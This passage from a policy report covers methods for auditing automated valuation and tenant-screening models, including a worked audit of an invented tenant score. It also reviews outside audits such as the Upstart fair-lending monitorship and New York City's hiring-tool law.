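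Copying the asking price does not explain the whole gap, because a listing also contains other information, such as a description of the home. Still, vendors expect accuracy to be much lower in pre-listing tests. HouseCanary has proposed minimum standards that require at least 80% of an AVM's values to fall within 10% of the price in an ordinary purchase test, but only 60% in a pre-listing test.

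Vendors disagree about which test result should count. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* favors the pre-listing test because 98% to 99% of homes are off the market at any time. Veros argued in 2025 that the choice should depend on how lenders use the model. For a home equity loan, the pre-listing test is clearly better. For a purchase, the AVM will normally have the listing data, so a pre-listing test understates how close its estimate will be to the sale price. But if the lender wants an independent check on that price, being close to it doesn't make the estimate better.

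A value recorded before listing can still influence the price it is later tested against if the owner has seen it. In *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) compared repeated snapshots of Zillow's pages for Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh and estimated that a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by about 0.66%. To separate this effect from features of the home that both Zillow and the seller could see, they used variation in the Zestimate that came from comparable homes in other neighborhoods, which the seller was unlikely to know about. The pre-listing test therefore works best for AVMs whose values owners do not see.

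Testing a model on estimates made before homes are listed can reveal that it depends on information that will not be available when a lender uses it. This test still measures error against the eventual sale price, so it cannot show that sale price was the wrong target.

### Checking the cases the user acted on

A model's errors can average zero across all cases even when it is wrong in most of the cases that lead to a decision. Zillow's home-buying business faced this risk because of adverse selection, since homeowners were more likely to accept offers that were too high.

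The same thing can happen when no owner is choosing whether to accept an offer. Suppose a bank runs an AVM on 10,000 homes whose values have not changed since their owners opened credit lines. The AVM's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 5%. If the bank cuts the credit line whenever the AVM shows a fall of at least 10%, it will cut about 230 lines, all by mistake, and the AVM's values for those homes will be about 12% too low on average. The bank needs a second valuation before it cuts a line, because the AVM's estimates are good enough for the whole portfolio but not for singling out individual homes.

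To run this test, the auditor needs a record of each decision and a way to learn the truth afterward. Few of the 230 homes will sell soon, so the auditor could order appraisals for a random sample of them, from appraisers who don't know the AVM's figure. For a tenant score, the landlord would have to accept some low-scoring applicants at random.

### Changing one input

An auditor who can run the model can change one fact and see whether the output changes. For a tenant score, the auditor submits the same application twice, once with the tenant paying the full $1,500 rent and once with a voucher reducing the tenant's share to $400. If the score stays the same, it doesn't account for the voucher. If the application has no place to enter a voucher, the auditor can conclude this without running the test.

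Changing one input or setting and rerunning the model is a good way to find facts the model leaves out. It can also expose an automated valuation model (AVM) that copies the asking price. If the auditor raises a home's asking price by 10%, changes nothing else, and the estimate rises by 8%, the model depends heavily on the asking price. A landlord could test a criminal record filter by shortening its lookback period from three years to one and counting how many past applicants it would no longer flag.

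A score that stays the same when the auditor adds a housing voucher may have the wrong target rather than a missing input, because a voucher should not affect a score that predicts only credit card debt. Changing an applicant's race would reveal little about a model that does not use race, because related inputs such as location would stay the same. Some changes also create unrealistic cases, such as a one-bedroom apartment with 4,000 square feet, for which the model has no comparable data.

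### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A developer can also look for another model that does the same job with a smaller gap between groups. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains why one often exists. Training involves many arbitrary choices, including which data and features to use and the order in which to process the data. Different choices can produce models that are almost equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. If two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, one may make most of its mistakes in a single group while the other's mistakes are spread more evenly.

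The developer trains many versions, discards those that are not accurate enough, and picks the one with the smallest disparity. A final check on new data is essential, because the best of 200 versions may have done well partly by luck. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends both a "vertical" search, which tries many versions of one type of model, such as a set of decision trees, and a "horizontal" search, which also compares different types.

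*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes statistical tools for estimating how much it would help to keep searching for a fairer model, so that a company can show it has searched enough. This addresses skeptics' objection that the search could go on forever, since one more attempt might always find a fairer model.

The harder dispute is over how much accuracy a company should have to give up to reduce disparity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better on at least one of these counts. A looser definition requires only equal overall performance, so it would allow a model that is more accurate for one group and less accurate for the other. Some people would accept a small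 overall loss for a large reduction in disparity.

Suppose two models judge the same 2,000 applicants. The first makes 200 mistakes and has a 15-point gap in rejection rates, while the second makes 204 mistakes and has a 7-point gap. Under the strict definition, the second is not an alternative because it makes more mistakes. But the four extra mistakes could easily be due to chance, and even if the difference is real, it may cost the landlord very little. Stating the loss in dollars makes the choice clearer than stating it as 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, though someone still has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth.

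Black and colleagues found that lenders' search methods vary widely, but they did their interviews before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its credit rules.

A more basic limitation of using the usual search to find a wrong objective is that every version predicts the same target. If the target is card debt, the accuracy a company refuses to give up is accuracy in predicting card debt. The search tests the objective only if it includes models with other targets, loss functions or inputs, and compares them all on an outcome the user cares about.

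### Which test catches which failure

In this table, "flags" means that a test can raise a suspicion, and "shows" means that it can provide evidence from data.

| Test | Wrong target | Outcomes only for accepted cases | Badly weighted errors | Wrong decision for the model | Missing fact or constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comparison | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Independent outcome | Shows | Only if it covers rejected cases | Shows, if measured in dollars | Shows | Flags |
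| Errors by group and price | Flags | No | Shows | No | Flags |
| Pre-listing valuation | No | No | No | Shows | No |
| Cases acted on | No | Only with outcomes for rejected cases | No | Shows | Flags |
| Changing one input | Flags | No | No | Flags | Shows |
| Search for alternatives | Only if it tries other targets | No | Only if it tries other loss functions | No | Only if it tries other inputs |

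### Auditing an invented tenant score

Suppose a company sells a tenant score from 0 to 100 and says it helps landlords avoid losses. A landlord rejects everyone who scores below 50. The company reports that the score correctly predicts 90% of the time whether someone will fall 90 days behind on a debt.

One test is to write down the model's goal, target and decision and compare them. In tenant screening, the goal is to avoid losses on a tenancy, the target is debt delinquency, and the decision is whether to accept an applicant. Even with perfect predictions of debt, the landlord would not know which applicants will cost it money. The company also does not list vouchers among its inputs.

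**Independent outcome and groups.** The landlord has ledgers for 1,000 tenants who moved in before it began using the score, so the score did not determine who is in the data. The auditor calculates their scores at move-in and adds up each tenant's unpaid rent, legal costs and empty months:

| Tenants | Number | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 50 or more, no voucher | 640 | $600 |
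| Score of 50 or more, voucher | 60 | $150 |
| Score below 50, no voucher | 160 | $1,500 |
| Score below 50, voucher | 140 | $400 |

The score has some value in predicting cost, since tenants below the cutoff cost an average of $987 a year, compared with $561 for the others. But the cutoff would reject 70% of the voucher holders and only 20% of the other tenants, and the rejected voucher holders cost less than the accepted tenants without vouchers.

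**Cases acted on.** The ledgers are a few years old, so the landlord accepts 40 low-scoring voucher holders by lottery. They cost an average of $430 in their first year. Forty tenants are too few for a precise figure, but the result gives no sign that the earlier pattern has changed. (The pre-listing test applies only to home valuations.)

The auditor changes one input in 50 applications, cutting the tenant's share of the rent from $1,500 to $400, and resubmits them. None of the scores change.

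**Search for alternatives.** The auditor fits new versions of the model to a different set of tenants and tests them on the original 1,000. Each version rejects the 300 tenants it rates as riskiest, and the auditor calculates what share of the landlord's total losses came from them:

| Target | Includes the tenant's share of rent? | Share of losses avoided | Voucher holders rejected | Others rejected |
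|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt delinquency | No (the original) | 43% | 70% | 20% |
| Debt delinquency | Yes | 43% | 70% | 20% |
| Landlord's losses | No | 46% | 60% | 22.5% |
| Landlord's losses | Yes | 55% | 25% | 31% |

Adding the tenant's share to the original model makes no difference because the share does not help predict debt. Changing the target helps a little, and making both changes helps much more.

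The auditor finds a specification failure. The score predicts debt well, but the landlord needs to know how much a tenancy is likely to cost. As a result, the score rejects voucher holders who cost landlords less than many of the tenants it accepts. Predicting debt more accurately would not fix this. The company should refit the score to landlords' losses and include the tenant's share of the rent. In this test, those changes would avoid more losses and reject far fewer voucher holders.

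## Which auditing arrangements have changed how a system works?

Only a few public cases show a company or agency changing a model, or the way people use it, after outsiders objected. In each case, the company or agency faced pressure to act, such as a lawsuit or bad publicity. Access to data helped outsiders find problems but did not guarantee a change. The lender Upstart gave an independent monitor unusual access and improved its testing, but it refused the monitor's key recommendation. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but employers don't have to fix a bad result, and few have posted an audit.

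### Who audits, what they see and what follows

| Arrangement | Who tests | What they can see | Can they publish? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | The company's own staff | Potentially everything the company has | Only if the company agrees | Managers decide |
| Vendor-paid review | A firm the vendor hires | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | The vendor decides, unless it has promised to act |
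| Matched testing | Civil rights groups, agencies or researchers | How a landlord treats similar applicants | Yes | A complaint or lawsuit |
| Litigation discovery | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts | What the company must hand over | Often not, because much of it is confidential | A settlement or judgment |
| Court-approved validation, as for SafeRent | An organization the settlement allows | What the parties arrange | Only if the parties arrange it | The company cannot use the score for the people concerned |
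| Public code and data, as in Cook County | Anyone | Whatever the office publishes | Yes | Nothing automatic |

The federal rule on automated valuation models relies mainly on lenders' own controls. Internal staff may find serious problems and get them fixed, but outsiders rarely hear about it, so the public record probably understates what internal validation achieves.

Matched testing compares two applicants who differ in only one characteristic, such as race. The emails to landlords in Minneapolis used this method. Auditors can use it without anyone's permission, but it is harder to use on a tenant score because invented applicants have no credit or court records. An outsider would need the vendor's help to resubmit a real file with one fact changed.

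### Do people win when they can see the evidence?

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that telling people why a system rejected them is of little use if they cannot check the answer. He collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms in seven fields from 2012 to 2025, and coded how much evidence the challengers obtained and whether they succeeded.

Full access means having the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access means seeing outputs or being able to infer patterns from overall figures. Success means a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a regulator's formal finding.

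| Evidence access | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access involved online platforms, which a federal law shields from many claims over what users post.

Twenty of the cases concern housing. In Stewart's list of them, challengers succeeded in eight of the nine finished cases with some access and in none of the three without. His summary figures for housing differ from this list, giving a success rate of 80% rather than 67% (eight of 12) and two cases without access rather than six.

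Some entries also conflict with court records. Stewart dates the CoreLogic appeal to 2024 and says the appeals court "reversed". The court heard the case that year but did not rule until February 2026, and it reversed only the small credit reporting award, not CoreLogic's win on the housing claim. He codes the plaintiffs' access as partial, but by the end of a ten-day trial they had the landlord's settings, the offense categories and Mikhail Arroyo's record, which seems to meet his definition of full access. They lost the housing claim because the judges thought the landlord had caused the refusal, so more evidence about the software might not have helped.

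The two sides in the SafeRent case agreed to mediation before formal discovery, and the complaint focused on credit history and housing vouchers. Stewart nevertheless codes the plaintiffs as having full access and writes that discovery revealed a score that treated retaliatory evictions like any others. The settlement limits when SafeRent may send a score but does not require a new formula, so Stewart also overstates the change when he notes that the company modified its algorithm.

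In his text, he cites a case against the brokerage Redfin as one where access was not enough, but in his list he records the challengers as having had no access. If the text is right, the housing figures become eight successes in ten cases with access and none in two cases without it.

Stewart did all the coding himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his judgments on access matched his original ones in 94% of them. He was consistent, but he could have made the same mistakes both times.

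Even if every case were coded correctly, the data would not show that access causes success. Suppose challengers bring 100 strong cases, which succeed 90% of the time, and 100 weak ones, which succeed 10% of the time, and seeing evidence doesn't change either rate. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, challengers succeed in 82% of cases with access and 18% of those without.

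Stewart acknowledges this problem. He adds that lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove, and that challengers may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. One of his coding rules makes the problem worse. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. A stronger case was therefore more likely to be coded as having access.

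Stewart proposes that people rejected partly because of an algorithm should be able to rerun their own application with changes, up to 50 times, without seeing inside the model. A voucher holder could quickly find out whether the voucher affects their score. As a precedent, he cites matched testing in housing, which dates back to 1968. He warns that a company could make the test version behave better than the real one, as in emissions cheating, so regulators would need to run surprise checks. There is no evidence yet on whether such a right would lead companies to change their models.

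### Academic audits and legal investigations

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 US lawsuits, settlements and regulatory complaints. It finds that academic methods often assume complete training data, while investigators may get inconsistent records from a company that has reasons to withhold them. Investigators also often don't know the race of the people affected.

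Chien and colleagues say investigators also need better methods for measuring disparate impact in complex systems, finding a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate, and tracing bias from one score into another. A tenant score that includes a credit score, for example, can pass on the credit score's bias.

In two legal settlements, companies agreed to change a model. The insurer Allstate, which denied discriminating, agreed to a new pricing algorithm in 2007. In 2022, Meta settled a federal case over housing ads on Facebook by agreeing to build a system that would narrow the difference, by sex and estimated race, between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. This came close to changing the objective, because it added a measurable constraint to how Meta delivered ads.

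Counting changed models is an imperfect way to judge audits, because an investigation can work well without producing a change. For example, New York's financial regulator examined Apple Card lending decisions after customers complained of sex discrimination, and found no violation of fair lending law.

Public data can help outsiders audit a company without its cooperation. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to report data on their loans, and a regulator used these reports to study racial disparities at credit unions. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 cited that research. Tenant screening companies have no similar federal duty to report.

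### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart's use of education data raised loan prices for people who had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test the model as an independent monitor.

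Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid for the monitor's work, up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings. The monitor received the data it needed for its tests but could see source code only if it reasonably needed to. It made the final decisions about its reports after hearing from both sides, but it could not publish Upstart's specific test results.

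Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, and the two groups promised not to sue over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and be free to sue again, but they could not ask a court to enforce Upstart's promise.

Upstart made some changes before the monitor had tested anything, so the monitor's findings could not have prompted them. It stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges with mostly minority students had the same average as other colleges. Public criticism and letters from senators may have prompted these changes.

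Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports no quantitative evidence that individual inputs acted as close substitutes for race or sex. It also reports lower approval rates for Black applicants, but Relman Colfax had noted earlier that this comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness and so did not by itself show a violation.

Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations. It strengthened the tests it runs before each model update and began searching for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate was significantly lower than the comparison group's and less than 90% of it. For example, approval rates of 34% for one group and 40% for the comparison group would trigger a search if the difference were significant, because 34% is 85% of 40%.

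The monitor also identified a model that would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor instead recommended a rule for judging future alternatives. The monitor and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

Suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of error of 0.5, and an alternative scores 79.7. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score lies within the existing model's likely range, 79.5 to 80.5. Upstart would compare the two models directly. If the margin of error on the 0.3 difference were only 0.1, it would conclude that the alternative was worse and reject it.

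Both calculations can be correct. Testing two models on the same borrowers can reveal a very small difference but can't show whether it matters. Upstart argued that it does, because the lenders and investors who fund its loans depend on accurate predictions. The monitor answered that developers build the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually do slightly worse. It added that if any drop in performance rules out an alternative, even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". But the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

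The monitor's rule also has a weakness. A margin of error usually shrinks as a company collects more data, so a lender with little data would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy than one with a lot. A dollar limit would avoid this, but the monitor estimated that an alternative would directly benefit Upstart while possibly costing its lenders and investors money.

The dispute also depended on what the model was meant to predict. The monitor found the alternative "essentially indistinguishable" from the existing model at predicting default alone, so the alternative's disadvantage seems to lie mainly in predicting early repayment. Even with this much access, the monitor did not examine whether the model had the right objective. It assumed that Upstart had a legitimate need to predict both default and early repayment, because testing that need was outside the scope of its analysis.

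The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart said it had developed a better way to reduce disparities but planned to use it mainly when the ratio of approval rates fell below 80%. The monitor did not verify how well the method worked.

### New York City's hiring audits

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Independent auditors compare how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but the law sets no minimum result that the tool must meet. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

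For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment. An employer that gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor is covered, but one that treats the score as a minor factor may not be. Outsiders can't tell how much weight an employer gives the score.

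Nearly all the posted audits reported that disadvantaged groups were selected at 80% or more of the comparison group's rate, which meets a common rule of thumb in US employment law. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, since publishing them could invite a discrimination suit. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which could be less than the cost of losing such a suit.

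The New York State Comptroller later audited the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it weak, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

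The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. The Washington Legal Foundation (August 2026) still cited the enforcement gaps as a current development. Stewart's table appears to list the Comptroller's audit as a success twice, although the audit documented a failure of enforcement and did not show that any hiring tool had changed.

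A similar law for tenant scores would also miss any wrong objective that affected all groups equally. Landlords, like employers, usually buy their software, so they and the auditors they hire may not have the vendor's training data.

### Features that coincide with a change

| System | What outsiders had | Pressure to act | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County assessments | Sales data, and code from a records request | Press coverage and an official review | A new assessor replaced the model |
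| SafeRent Score | Marketing material and some confidential documents | A class action | The company agreed to limit scores for voucher holders |
| WinnResidential's CrimSAFE settings | No audit | New federal guidance | The landlord stopped flagging most pending charges |
| Upstart's model | Lending data and model tests | Public criticism and possible lawsuits | The company changed its inputs and testing but refused the monitor's rule for alternatives |
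| New York hiring tools | A few posted audits | Fines, with weak enforcement | No documented change |

Changes were more closely associated with pressure to act than with outsiders' access. WinnResidential and SafeRent made changes although outsiders had limited access. CoreLogic's opponents saw a great deal of evidence but won no change from the company. They had more success with the landlord, WinnResidential. Ten days after a state agency held a hearing on a complaint by Mikhail Arroyo's mother, WinnResidential let him move in, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

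The evidence is thin. The cases came to public attention because someone complained, and nobody has compared similar companies with and without a particular kind of audit. Several pressures acted at once, so it's hard to credit any one of them with the changes. Cook County is the only case in the table with a published evaluation of results before and after the change. None of the cases clearly shows a company replacing a wrong target with a better one because of an audit.
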